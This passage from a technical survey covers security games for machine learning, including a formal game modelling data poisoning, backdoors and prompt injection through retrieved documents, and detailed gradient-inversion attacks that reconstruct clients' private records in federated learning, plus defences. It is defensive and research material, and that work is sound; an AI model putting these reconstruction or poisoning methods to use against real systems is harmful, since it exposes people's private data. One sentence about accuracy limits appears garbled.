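
Adv ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

With δ close to zero, this is about 0.05 at ε = 0.1 and 0.46 at ε = 1. An advantage of 0.46 means guessing correctly 73 per cent of the time. The same limits apply to membership inference, because that reduction has c = 1.

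### One game for training and use

These privacy games measure what a trained model reveals, and some let the adversary contribute training data, since poisoning can increase leakage. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) puts training and use into a single game and describes the adversary by a set of permissions. In each of r rounds, the system draws a corpus from `source`, the collection of all available data, and trains on that corpus. Afterwards it turns a prompt and a context, such as retrieved documents, into a result. A predicate φ is true when the result is correct, useful and harmless for that prompt and context.

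The game proceeds as follows.

1. Before each round, the adversary sees the current model if it has `see_model` for the round before. It then submits a corpus. The challenger trains on this corpus if the adversary has `inject_learn` for the round, and otherwise uses its own.
2. After the last round, the adversary sees the finished model if it has `see_model` for that round, and can query the model if it has `black_box`.
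3. The adversary submits a prompt and a context. Without `inject_infer`, the challenger replaces the context with an empty one.
4. The challenger runs the model. The adversary wins if φ is false and the win is not trivial.

Familiar attacks correspond to particular permissions:

| Attack | Permissions |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | `inject_learn`, for a pre-training or fine-tuning round |
| Backdoor | `inject_learn`, plus `inject_infer` if the trigger arrives in the context |
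| Prompt injection through a retrieved document | `inject_infer` |
| White-box attack on the finished model | `see_model` for the last round |
| Attack through an online service | `black_box` |

A system can fail without any attacker, so Villa and colleagues subtract the probability of such a failure from the adversary's probability of winning. If the system satisfies φ with probability at least p when nobody interferes, the advantage is Pr[A wins] − (1 − p). Unlike Salem and colleagues, they do not rescale it.

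The game must exclude trivial wins. An adversary who controls every corpus can teach the model that elephants fly and then ask whether they do. This works against any system that learns, so without the exclusion no learner would count as secure. A second predicate, ψ, cancels such wins based on how the adversary changed each corpus and on the final prompt, context and result. Villa and colleagues do not specify ψ, and it is hard to define well. If ψ cancelled every win in which the model repeats what the poison taught it, it would also cancel backdoors. It is safer to set a poisoning budget, making ψ true whenever the adversary has changed more than k records.

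Villa and colleagues say that nobody can implement φ, so a tester needs a stand-in for it. The game also cannot represent an outsider who controls a web page but not the user's question, because the adversary chooses the prompt in every version. A system that is secure in the game is still secure against this weaker attacker, but the outsider may be unable to carry out an attack that wins the game.

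The game doesn't cover gradient leakage. If each round were one step of plain gradient descent, an adversary who saw the model before and after could compute only the average gradient for the whole corpus. No permission reveals the gradient that one client sends. The winning condition doesn't fit either, because φ applies only to what the model returns to a prompt. A server can reconstruct a photograph from a gradient and keep it without making φ false. Gradient leakage is therefore a counterexample to Villa and colleagues' argument that all confidentiality problems reduce to whether prompt, context and result satisfy φ.

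The shared definition makes it possible to prove bounds for systems built from parts. Villa and colleagues consider a model that proposes results and a second model that accepts or rejects them. If the two work properly with probabilities p₁ and p₂ when nobody attacks, the combination works properly with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. Two parts at 0.99 therefore guarantee at least 0.98, but two at 0.7 guarantee only 0.4. A similar sum bounds the adversary's advantage.

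### Winning without looking at the model

A badly written game can make a system appear to leak information when it does not. In the membership game above, a "non-member" drawn from 𝒟 may also be in S. One published variant avoids this by drawing non-members only from outside S, but Salem and colleagues, following Yeom and colleagues, give an example in which this change makes the measurement invalid.

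Let one record, x₀, have probability 1/2, and let m other records share the remaining half equally. With n draws, x₀ is in the training set except with probability 1/2ⁿ. Under the variant rule, x₀ is almost never the non-member challenge, although it is the challenge in half of the member cases. An adversary who ignores the model and answers "member" exactly when it sees x₀ has an advantage of at least 1/2 − 1/2ⁿ. With n = 10, this is 0.499. Under the original rule, member and non-member challenges both follow 𝒟, so an adversary who ignores the model has an advantage of exactly zero. However, even a perfect attack then has an advantage a little below 1.

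The same problem arises on a larger scale when members and non-members come from different populations, such as two hospitals. An adversary can then win by recognising which hospital supplied the training data. Salem and colleagues proved that the advantage in such a game is at most the largest advantage in inferring membership within one population plus the largest advantage in telling two populations apart. A high advantage in this game is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the model has memorised anyone's data.

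### Poisoners who can see the data

Games can also isolate how much one piece of knowledge helps an adversary. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (Deng, Garg and colleagues, 2020) defines two poisoning games that differ only in the order of two steps. A data-oblivious adversary knows the learning algorithm and the data distribution, and must submit its k poison records before the challenger draws the training set. A data-aware adversary sees the training set before submitting its records. Both must keep each record's values within a fixed limit, since a single record with unlimited values could outweigh all the others.

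The learner in both games is Lasso, a form of linear regression that minimises

‖Y − Xθ‖² + 2λ‖θ‖₁

where X holds the records' features, Y the outcomes, and ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, and the features with non-zero weights are the ones Lasso selects as relevant. Medical researchers might use it to find the genes involved in a disease. The adversary wins if the poison changes which features Lasso selects.

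Deng and colleagues proved that for any budget k and any two probabilities ε₁ < ε₂ between 0 and 1, such as 1 per cent and 99 per cent, there is a problem with normally distributed data in which every data-oblivious adversary wins with probability at most ε₁, but some data-aware adversary wins with probability at least ε₂.

The proof relies on chance correlations. An irrelevant feature may happen to track the outcome in the sample closely enough that k poison records would get it selected. This is unlikely for any one feature, but with enough features it almost certainly happens for at least one. The data-aware adversary finds such a feature and uses its whole poisoning budget on it. The data-oblivious adversary cannot tell the irrelevant features apart, and the limit on each record's size prevents it from attacking them all at once.

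In experiments on artificial data with 300 records and 500,000 features, Deng and colleagues varied how many records the attacker could see, from none to all. An attacker who saw none needed considerably more poison on average. On two genetic datasets, seeing even half the records was not enough to identify the most vulnerable feature. On images of handwritten digits, which are less noisy, seeing a smaller share of the records helped.

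The theorem shows that such problems exist for one learner, with the number of features chosen to make the gap appear. It does not establish how large the gap is for a neural network. Still, a defence proved or tested against one type of poisoner may not be equally strong against the other, and keeping training data secret can be a real defence. Deng and colleagues distinguish this from security through obscurity because the adversary knows everything except the random draw, which acts as a secret key. Villa and colleagues' poisoner is data-oblivious because it receives `source` but not the corpus the challenger drew. A proof in their game would therefore not cover a poisoner who had seen the corpus, unless the draw were deterministic.

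### Does confidentiality rule out usefulness?

Villa and colleagues make the much stronger claim that current approaches to keeping training data confidential fundamentally conflict with a model's usefulness. Their proof concerns a classifier that learns from n labelled pictures to call cats *a* and dogs *b*. Let p be the probability that it labels a new picture correctly, and let Adv be the largest advantage of any adversary in the distinguishing game. The proof has four premises.

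1. The labels are arbitrary names, so the learner does equally well if *a* means dog and *b* means cat.
2. Changing one training record changes the probability of any outcome by at most Adv.
3. Reversing the labels one picture at a time leads from the correct dataset to the fully reversed one in n steps.
4. After training on the correct dataset, the model gives a new cat the label *a* with probability p. After training on the reversed one, it does so with probability 1 − p.

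By the second and third premises, the two probabilities in the fourth differ by at most n·Adv. So 2p − 1 ≤ n·Adv, and

p ≤ 1/2 + n·Adv/2

Cryptographers usually require Adv to be negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of n. The last term then vanishes as n grows, leaving the classifier no better than a coin flip.

The reasoning is valid. The first premise is reasonable for a learner that starts from nothing, but it fails for a language model that has already learned the word "cat". The conclusion also depends on Adv being almost zero, and differential privacy in practice does not come close to that. Once n·Adv reaches 1, the bound on p is 1 and excludes nothing, so with 60,000 pictures the argument works only if Adv is below 1/60,000. At ε = 0.1, which most practitioners would call strict, differential privacy allows an Adv of 0.05, and the formula limits p to about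 1,500.

A tighter calculation doesn't support the claim either. If δ = 0, n changes can multiply a probability by at most e^(nε), so p ≤ 1/(1 + e^(−nε)). With 60,000 pictures and ε = 0.0001, this bound still allows an accuracy of 99.75 per cent.

A simple learner shows that privacy and accuracy can coexist under all four premises. Suppose a fixed public rule already sorts pictures into two groups, cats and dogs, and the learner only has to find out which name belongs to which group. Each training record adds +1 or −1 to a total, depending on which way of assigning the names it supports. Replacing a record changes the total by at most 2, so adding random noise from the Laplace distribution with a typical size of 2/ε makes the result differentially private. At ε = 1 the noise is usually a few units, while 60,000 consistent records give a total of 60,000, so the learner is practically never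 wrong.

So the conflict is real for near-perfect indistinguishability and disappears at moderate ε, though noise still reduces accuracy by an amount that varies with the task. Villa and colleagues recommend removing sensitive records, restricting who can use a model trained on them, or filtering the results, instead of treating every record as confidential. They acknowledge that someone must then identify the sensitive information, which is another classification problem.

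Their argument is stronger for facts that appear in only one record. Differential privacy lets a model learn what many records have in common, such as the difference between cats and dogs. But if only one document contains the answer to a question, a model that answers correctly only when trained on that document reveals that the document was in its training data. At ε = 0.1 and negligible δ, training on the document can raise the probability of a correct answer by at most five percentage points.

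## When a gradient determines the training data exactly

An informed server, which has all but one of a client's records, can obtain the last record's gradient by subtraction. For one common type of layer, a single division then recovers the record from that gradient. Recovering a batch of unknown records is much harder, but researchers have found several ways to do it exactly or to any desired accuracy.

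### One record

A fully connected layer computes z = Wx + b, where x is the input, W a matrix of weights and b a vector of biases. Each entry of z belongs to one neuron, which has its own row of weights and its own bias:

zᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ

Let cᵢ = ∂L/∂zᵢ be the rate at which the loss changes with zᵢ. Raising the bias by a small amount raises zᵢ by the same amount, so the bias gradient is cᵢ. Raising the first weight by that amount raises zᵢ by x₁ times as much, so its gradient is cᵢx₁, and the other weights follow the same pattern. Therefore

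∂L/∂wᵢ = cᵢx and ∂L/∂bᵢ = cᵢ

and dividing the first by the second gives x. The factor cᵢ depends on the label and on the rest of the network, but it cancels.

For example, suppose a single neuron with w = (1, −1) and b = 0 outputs the prediction ŷ, and the loss is ½(ŷ − y)², so that c = ŷ − y. For the record x = (2, 3) with y = 1, the prediction is −1 and c is −2. The weight gradient is then (−4, −6) and the bias gradient is −2. Dividing the first by the second gives (2, 3), which is x. The server has the weights, so it can also compute ŷ = −1 and recover the label, y = ŷ − c = 1.

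*Cutting Through Privacy* (Diana, Nusser and colleagues, 2025) traces this identity to Phong and colleagues (2017). It holds for any activation function, but the bias gradient must not be zero, so it reveals nothing about a record that the model already predicts perfectly. If the layer is not the network's first, the ratio gives the input to that layer, which may be a heavily processed version of the data.

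### Two records

We now add a second record, x = (1, 0) with y = 0. Its prediction is 1, so c = 1, its weight gradient is (1, 0) and its bias gradient is 1. The summed gradients are (−3, −6) for the weights and −1 for the bias. Their ratio is (3, 6), which is a mixture of the two records, 2·(2, 3) − 1·(1, 0), and matches neither. The coefficients in such a mixture always add to one, but some can be negative, so the result may lie far from any real record. Averaging the gradients instead of summing them gives the same ratio.

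A single record x = (3, 6) with y = −2 has the same gradients as the pair, so no method could separate the two records using this neuron alone. Wang, Lee and Lei (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably*, give a counting condition that the gradient needs at least as many entries as the batch has unknowns. A batch of B records with d features and one label each has B(d + 1) unknowns. The pair has six unknowns, but the neuron's gradient has only three entries. The gradient of a layer of 1,000 neurons that takes images of 3,072 values as input has about three million entries, while a batch of 128 such images has fewer than 400,000 unknowns.

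Even when a gradient contains enough numbers to determine the batch, finding the batch can be hard. Wang and colleagues point out that for arbitrary networks the problem is NP-complete even with a single record, so nobody knows a fast general method. Every exact attack on a batch therefore relies on some special structure in the network.

### Isolation and the convex hull

One such structure comes from ReLU, a common activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If zᵢ is negative for some record, small changes to neuron i's weights don't affect the output for that record, so the record adds nothing to the neuron's gradient. If only one record in the batch activates the neuron, the ratio for that neuron therefore equals that record exactly, however large the batch.

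A record can be isolated only if it is a vertex of the batch's convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains every record. The inputs for which wᵢ·x + bᵢ = 0 form a flat boundary, which is a line if each record has two features and a hyperplane in general. To isolate a record, this boundary must have that record on one side and all the others on the other. If four records sit at the corners of a square and a fifth at its centre, a straight line can separate any one corner from the other four records, but not the centre.

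Diana and colleagues used known results about random points to bound how many of n records any isolation attack can be expected to recover from one full-batch gradient.

| How the n records are distributed in d dimensions | Expected number recovered grows no faster than |
|---|---|
| Uniformly in a ball | n^((d−1)/(d+1)) |
| Uniformly in a cube | (log n)^(d−1) |
| Normally, with independent features | (log n)^((d−1)/2) |

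In every case, the recovered fraction falls towards zero as n grows with d fixed. For points in a disc (d = 2), the first bound is n^(1/3), so increasing n from a thousand to a million records raises the bound only tenfold.

The theorem matters most for tabular data with few columns. If there are at most d + 1 records in d dimensions, all of them are normally vertices of their convex hull, just as three points in a plane normally form a triangle. An image has thousands of values, so in a batch of 128 images the hull usually rules out none of them. Whether an image is isolated then depends on chance, because some neuron's boundary has to happen to cut it off from the others.

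### Subtracting each recovered record

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, get past the limit by continuing after the isolated records run out. In the two-record example, suppose the server has already recovered x = (1, 0) and y = 0 from another neuron. It can compute that record's gradients, (1, 0) and 1, and subtract them from the sums. This leaves (−4, −6) and −2, and the ratio is (2, 3). For a whole batch the procedure is:

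1. Divide the weight gradient by the bias gradient at every neuron. Each ratio is a candidate, which may be a record or a mixture.
2. Test each candidate by running it through the server's own copy of the model with every possible label. For a real record with the right label, the computed bias gradient matches the observed one. A mixture matches under no label.
3. Subtract the gradients of all confirmed records at every neuron.
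4. Repeat until no new candidate passes the test.

The test in the second step keeps the server from subtracting a mixture by mistake, which would corrupt everything that follows. It also reveals each record's label and confirms that the record is genuine.

The method comes from Luby transform codes, which protect messages against data loss. The sender transmits many check bits, each combining a random subset of the message bits. The receiver finds a check bit with only one unknown message bit, reads that bit, and removes it from the other check bits. Some of those then have only one unknown left, so the receiver can repeat the process. Here the records are the message bits and the neurons are the check bits.

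The hull bound applies only to records isolated from the whole original batch, and this procedure shrinks the hull as it removes records. Once two neighbouring corners of the square are gone, the centre is a vertex of the remaining hull, and a line can cut it off. Luby's guarantee doesn't carry over either, because it requires random subsets, and here the data determine which records activate which neurons. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi therefore have experiments but no theorem on how far the cascade goes.

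A passive server recovered 94 to 100 per cent of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128, but results on other data were very different.

| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| HARUS (phone motion-sensor data) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
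| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The cascade can start because, with real data, some neurons respond to very few records. A neuron whose weights point away from the average image stays inactive for nearly every record and activates only for an unusual one. If a neuron instead had an independent 50% chance of activating for each record, the probability that exactly one record in a batch of 100 activated it would be about 10⁻²⁸. In one batch of 256, successive passes recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 records before the cascade stopped. The first records recovered were unusual, such as especially dark photographs, so an average recovery rate understates the risk to someone whose record is unusual.

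All of these experiments used a two-layer network at random initialisation, so their results apply to the start of training. They also used 64-bit arithmetic, while training normally uses 32 bits or fewer. At that lower precision, rounding errors could build up as the server subtracts one record after another.

### Factoring the gradient

Another group of attacks works on all the neurons at once. Stack their weight gradients into a matrix G with one row per neuron. For a layer with m neurons and a batch of b records,

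G = D Xᵀ

where the columns of X are the records, and D has m rows and b columns whose entries are the rates c for each neuron and record. The rank of G is then at most b, meaning that every row is a combination of the same b vectors. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits G into two factors L and R of the same shapes as D and Xᵀ. Infinitely many pairs of factors have the product G, however, and the technique almost never produces the right pair.

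*SPEAR* (Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues, 2024) proved that exactly one b × b matrix Q corrects the factors, so that D = LQ and Xᵀ = Q⁻¹R. The proof requires D and X to have full rank and the batch size b to exceed neither the number of neurons nor the number of input features. For 20 CIFAR-10 images, this reduces the search from 61,440 pixel values to the 400 entries of Q.

The zeros that ReLU produces in D make it possible to find Q. At random initialisation, about half the entries of D are zero, because about half the neurons are inactive for any given record. If q is a column of Q, then Lq is a column of D, so about half its entries are zero. For a wrong q, Lq mixes several columns of D and has far fewer zeros. SPEAR picks b − 1 rows of L at random and solves for the q that makes Lq zero on those rows. If some column of D is zero on the same rows, q is the matching column of Q, up to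 a scale factor that the bias gradient supplies. The attack discards any q for which Lq has too few zeros, then assembles Q and checks that the reconstructed records would activate the right neurons.

A random choice of rows works with probability about b/2^(b−1), or roughly 1 in 26,000 for a batch of 20. A computer can make that many guesses quickly, and Dimitrov and colleagues recovered 99 per cent of batches of 20 images, some as large as 720 × 720 pixels, in under three minutes each. But each extra record nearly halves the probability. With a layer of 200 neurons, the success rate fell from 99 per cent at 20 records to 63 per cent at 24, because more batches needed over two billion guesses, the attack's limit. Dimitrov and colleagues also proved that, given exponential time, the same method recovers much larger batches with high probability. The gradient therefore still contains the data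 from these larger batches, which are protected by the amount of computation needed to extract it.

*SPEAR++* (Bakarsky, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) avoids that computation by replacing the random guesses with optimisation. The attack starts from a random vector q of length 1 and adjusts it to minimise the sum of the absolute values of the entries of Lq, which favours choices of q for which Lq has many zeros. This is a form of dictionary learning, the problem of expressing data as combinations of a few unknown components. The problem is NP-hard in general, but fast algorithms usually succeed when there are many more neurons than records. With 1,000 neurons, the attack recovered every test batch of 65 CIFAR-10 images, 41 per cent of batches of 100 and no batch of 150. With 4,000 neurons, it recovered every batch of 150. The largest recoverable batch grows with the width of the layer, but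 slightly less than proportionally.

These percentages are shares of whole batches, whereas Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi report shares of individual records, so the results aren't directly comparable. In a network with 1,000 neurons, their cascade recovered two-thirds of the records in CIFAR-10 batches of 128. That batch size is between the one where SPEAR++ sometimes succeeds and the one where it always fails.

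Bakarsky and colleagues also tested FedAvg, in which the server receives only the combined result of many local training steps. With 150 images, a layer of 4,000 neurons and 75 local steps (15 passes through the data in batches of 30), they recovered 92 per cent of batches. They used a looser standard here, which accepts very good copies that are not pixel-perfect.

### A problem from cryptography

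*Perfect Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024) treats the same product G = D Xᵀ as a hidden subset sum problem. The ordinary subset sum problem is to find which numbers in a known list add up to a given target. In the hidden version, the numbers are secret too, and only the sums of many different subsets are available. If every entry of D were 0 or 1, each neuron's gradient would be the sum of the records that activate it, and recovering the batch would be exactly this problem.

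Cryptographers have algorithms for this problem that use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Li and colleagues used three of them to recover batches of 10 records without any error, and a batch of 40 CIFAR-10 images of cats. Those images all had the same label, and earlier attacks often failed when several records shared a label. The running time grows roughly as B⁹ for a batch of B records, so doubling the batch multiplies it by about 512. If secure aggregation hides the individual updates of N clients, the server has to separate NB records and the time grows as N⁹B⁹, so the attack takes about a billion times as long with ten clients as with one.

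Li and colleagues call this a strong defence, but B⁹ is the complexity of the known lattice algorithms, and faster ones may exist. SPEAR++ has since handled much larger batches. The analysis also assumes that the entries of D are 0 or 1, whereas the active entries in a real network take many values. Li and colleagues expect that case to be harder for their method and leave it open.

### Recovery from random weights

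Wang and colleagues use neither the ratio nor the zeros. They consider a two-layer network f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼσ(wⱼ·x) with m neurons, activation function σ and squared loss, and look at the gradients of the output weights aⱼ. Apart from a constant factor, these are

gⱼ = Σᵢ rᵢ σ(wⱼ·xᵢ)

where rᵢ is the model's error on record i. The server draws every wⱼ at random from a normal distribution and sets every aⱼ to 1/m. In a wide network the errors then hardly depend on any single neuron, so the m gradients are approximately the values of one function, g(w) = Σᵢ rᵢσ(w·xᵢ), at m random points.

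A result from statistics called Stein's lemma converts these values into derivatives. The average of g(w) multiplied by a suitable polynomial in w equals the average third derivative of g, which is

T = Σᵢ λᵢ xᵢ ⊗ xᵢ ⊗ xᵢ

Here λᵢ is a number, and x ⊗ x ⊗ x is the three-way array, or tensor, whose entry (j, k, l) is xⱼxₖxₗ. If the records are linearly independent, T has only one decomposition of this kind, so decomposing it gives the records. A matrix has many factorisations, which is why SPEAR needs the zeros to find Q. For some activation functions, the tensor method needs the fourth derivative instead.

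The error shrinks as the network gets wider. Wang and colleagues proved that a width proportional to the number of input features is enough, up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the batch size. Their proof covers ReLU, tanh and sigmoid activations, and small batches. It also shows that a gradient can reveal records the model has not memorised, because the network has random weights and has not been trained on the data.

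### Text

McMahan and colleagues had noticed that in some networks the gradient reveals which words a user typed. *DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) recovers the words in order. It attacks transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer represents each token at each position as a vector, and its attention layers multiply these vectors by a matrix of query weights. That multiplication is a linear layer, so its gradient is a low-rank product like G, and it combines the vectors for the tokens in the batch.

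Because the vocabulary is finite, the server can try every token at every position. It keeps those whose vectors are combinations of the vectors in the first layer's gradient, within a small tolerance. The server then assembles the remaining tokens into candidate sentences, runs them through the first layer, and applies the same test to the second layer's gradient. In an encoder, a transformer in which each position can affect every other, the server has to test complete sentences. If two tokens remain at each of ten positions, there are 1,024 sentences to test. In a decoder, later tokens don't affect earlier positions, so the server can check one token at a time from left to right.

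The test fails when the batch has so many tokens that their vectors span the whole space, because every token in the vocabulary then passes. It also requires a finite list of possibilities, so it can't recover photographs. A successor, GRAIN, uses the same filtering to rebuild graphs, such as molecular structures, from their parts.

### What each attack needs

Apart from the FedAvg test of SPEAR++, the results above are for a single gradient step by one client, with no noise added. When Bakarsky and colleagues added a little noise to the gradients of batches of 150 images, they still recovered 88 per cent of the batches, by the looser standard they used for FedAvg. The attacks differ in their other conditions.

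| Attack | Layer | Activation | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of gradients | Fully connected, with a bias | Any | One record |
| Successive subtraction (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi) | Fully connected first layer; 1,000 neurons in tests | ReLU | About 128 on some data, under 64 on others |
| *SPEAR* | Fully connected, with at least as many neurons and input features as records | ReLU | About 25 |
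| *SPEAR++* | The same; 200 to 4,000 neurons in tests | ReLU | 65 with 1,000 neurons, 150 with 4,000 |
| Hidden subset sum (Li and colleagues) | Fully connected first layer | ReLU, with D simplified to zeros and ones | 40 |
| Tensor decomposition (Wang and colleagues) | Fully connected, random normal weights, width proportional to input size | ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and others | Small compared with input size |
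| *DAGER* | Attention layers of a transformer | Not restricted to ReLU | Fewer tokens than the vectors have dimensions |

These attacks require a fully connected layer, so they can't be used directly on many image models, which begin with convolutional layers that scan the picture with small filters. Dimitrov and colleagues attacked one such model, VGG16, by recovering the inputs to its first fully connected layer almost perfectly. They needed an approximate method to turn those inputs back into pictures, and the results were not exact.

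### Servers that alter the model

An active server can choose weights and biases that make the records easier to separate. Diana and colleagues proposed an attack that compares the same client's gradients over several rounds while moving a neuron's boundary through the data. If the gradient changes between two positions, at least one record lies between them. The server narrows the gaps until each contains one record, then recovers the records in order. In 50 rounds, the attack recovered nearly all of a HARUS batch of 4,096. The client has to use the same data every time, which is plausible for a hospital that takes part throughout but not for a phone that may appear only once. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's attack needs only one round. The server adjusts the biases to control how many records activate each neuron and keep the cascade going. This attack recovered more than 90 per cent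 of batches of several hundred on many datasets.

The multi-round attack could not distinguish a gap holding one record from a gap holding two very close together, and when there were two it returned a mixture of them. An attacker would notice a mixture of photographs, but a false row of ages and incomes looks much like a real one, which may have made tabular data seem safer than they are. In *No More Guessing*, Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) added an algebraic test that certifies when a gap contains exactly one record. The server then stops searching that gap and uses its remaining queries elsewhere. Their attack also recovers the value the model was meant to predict, even when it is a continuous number such as an income.

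All of this assumes that clients accept whatever model they receive. *Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) argues that they don't have to, and that an active attack cannot be both highly effective and hard to detect. Some attacks insert an extra layer, which standard software rejects or ignores because it doesn't match the client's copy of the model. Others leave unusual patterns in the weights. SEER is the hardest to detect because it uses training to shape the model, so the weights look natural.

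SEER singles out one record by a property such as being the darkest image in the batch, and succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time with batches of 512. Wang and Li attribute this success to batch normalisation, which rescales each record using the average of the whole batch and so lets one record's gradient depend on the others. Many newer networks normalise each record separately. Without batch normalisation, an attacker has to guess a range of brightness that will contain exactly one record, and the guaranteed chance of success falls to about 1/e, or 37 per cent. FedAvg also hinders the attack, because the client's own training steps gradually overwrite the server's changes.

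Wang and Li propose that clients wanting a direct check run five trial training steps on 128 local records. The client tracks the average, spread and largest value of the weights in the most vulnerable layers, and withdraws from the round if any of them shifts abnormally. The highest anomaly scores stayed below 4,000 in a model that had not been tampered with, but the scores for some biases reached nearly 100 billion under one attack. The check took less than a second on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, but would probably take longer on a phone.

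Wang and Li conclude that active attacks are not a serious threat to practical federated learning. Their experiments predate both 2026 attacks, which change the model in different ways. Their check also can't detect a passive server, because such a server sends out the unaltered model.

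## Reconstructing data from a gradient by optimisation and inference

The exact attacks can't recover a photograph directly from a convolutional layer, but an attacker can still search for it. The attacker starts with a guess at the data, computes the gradient that the guess would produce, and changes the guess until its gradient matches the one the client sent.

### Gradient matching

Let g be the client's gradient, and let x′ and y′ be the attacker's guesses at the inputs and labels. The attacker chooses them to

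minimise D(∇L(x′, y′), g) + λR(x′)

Here D is a distance between gradients, R is a regulariser that penalises guesses that do not look like real data, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The server has the model, so it can solve this by gradient descent on the pixels while keeping the parameters fixed.

Zhu, Liu and Han introduced the method in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019). They searched for the image and its label together, using the squared distance between gradients and no regulariser. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues note in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) that Zhu, Liu and Han's public code attacked simple networks with smooth sigmoid activations.

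The follow-up iDLG (2020) removed the label from the search by reading it from the last layer's gradient. For a single record and the usual cross-entropy loss, the bias gradient for class k is pₖ − 1 if k is the right class and pₖ otherwise, where pₖ is the predicted probability of class k. Only the right class has a negative entry, so the sign reveals the label. With several records, the gradient combines their entries, but attackers can usually still recover the labels if no two records share one.

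Geiping and colleagues (2020) replaced squared distance with cosine distance, which compares the directions of two gradients and ignores their lengths. Their regulariser R was total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, which is small for photographs and large for noise. Their attack worked on ResNets, a family of much deeper image classifiers. Later attacks mostly changed the regulariser, or searched only among images that a pretrained generator can produce.

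### The same search as inference

Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage*, asked what the best possible attacker would do. Their adversary knows the distribution of the data, p(x), and the distribution of the gradient that a client with data x sends, p(g | x), which includes the effect of any defence. A reconstruction succeeds if it lies within a distance δ of the truth. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each candidate after seeing g satisfies

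p(x | g) ∝ p(g | x) p(x)

and the best strategy is to pick the point whose surrounding ball of radius δ contains the most of this probability. As δ shrinks, this becomes maximising log p(g | x) + log p(x).

Suppose the client adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every entry, and the prior p(x) is proportional to exp(−βR(x)). The attacker should then minimise

‖∇L(x′) − g‖² + 2σ²βR(x′)

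This is gradient matching with λ = 2σ²β, so the noisier the gradient, the more the attacker should rely on the prior. Other attacks correspond to other assumptions.

| Attack | Implied noise in the gradient | Implied prior over images |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Gaussian | All images equally likely |
| Geiping and colleagues | More likely to change a gradient's length than its direction | Neighbouring pixels are similar |
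| GradInversion (2021) | Gaussian | Similar neighbours, moderate pixel values, and typical averages inside the network |

Balunović and colleagues tested a defence that sets a random half of the gradient's entries to zero and adds Gaussian noise to the result. On single CIFAR-10 images and an untrained network, a Bayesian attack that modelled this defence reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 20.7 decibels, compared with 18.7 for an attack using cosine distance and 16.6 for one using squared distance. The Bayesian attack's mean squared error was roughly 2.6 times smaller than that of the squared-distance attack. When the defence was Gaussian noise alone, the two performed equally well, as the theory predicts.

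The formula is optimal, but a program can only approximate it, because nobody knows p(x) for photographs and the integral over the ball is intractable. The attack in this test used a rough prior and evaluated one point in each ball.

### Uniqueness

A search that brings D to zero has found data with the right gradient, but they may not be the client's data. Take again the model that predicts θx with loss (θx − y)², and suppose the server knows that θ = 1 and y = 6. A record x then has the gradient

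g = 2x(x − 6)

The records x = 2 and x = 4 both give a gradient of −16. This one equation has two solutions even though it has only one unknown, so an attacker needs a prior to choose between them.

*SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024) offers a theorem that if a batch has too many unknowns to meet the counting condition for exact attacks, some other batch has the same gradient. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters and a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so beyond roughly 75 images a batch has more unknowns than the gradient has values. The theorem needs some regularity conditions, since a single equation such as x₁² + x₂² = 0 can determine two unknowns. More importantly, an attack may still succeed when the theorem holds, because the other batch may look like static, which a prior would rule out, or may differ from the real one by an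 invisible amount.

Having enough equations doesn't guarantee that a gradient identifies a single record either. Zhang, Hong and colleagues note in *Understanding Deep Gradient Leakage via Inversion Influence Functions* (2023) that all records the model fits perfectly have a gradient of zero, however many parameters the model has.

### Stability

Even a unique answer is of little use to an attacker if a small error in g changes it a lot. In the one-parameter model, the derivative of g with respect to x is 4x − 12. At x = 2 this is −4, so an error of 0.02 in g changes the answer by about 0.005. At x = 3 the derivative is zero, and the same error can change the answer by 0.1, twenty times as much.

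With many inputs and parameters, the Jacobian J takes the place of this derivative. It is the matrix whose entries give the rate at which each entry of the gradient changes with each input value. If the input moves by a small amount u, the gradient moves by about Jᵀu. An attacker who receives g + δ and matches it by least squares therefore makes an error of

u ≈ (JJᵀ)⁻¹Jδ

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the expected squared error is σ² Σ 1/λᵢ, where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of JJᵀ. A small eigenvalue corresponds to a change to the image that hardly affects the gradient, so noise hides that change well. If no eigenvalue is zero, no other input nearby has the same gradient, but a distant one can, as x = 4 does above.

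In a small convolutional network, Zhang and colleagues found a few eigenvalues near 0.01 while the largest exceeded 1. The same amount of noise can therefore produce a squared error a hundred times larger in one direction than in another. J also depends on the record. When they added the same noise to the gradients of different handwritten digits, some stayed well hidden and others remained easy to recover, so the average error gave a false impression of safety. The formula assumes small noise and an attacker who always finds the best match.

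### Finding the answer

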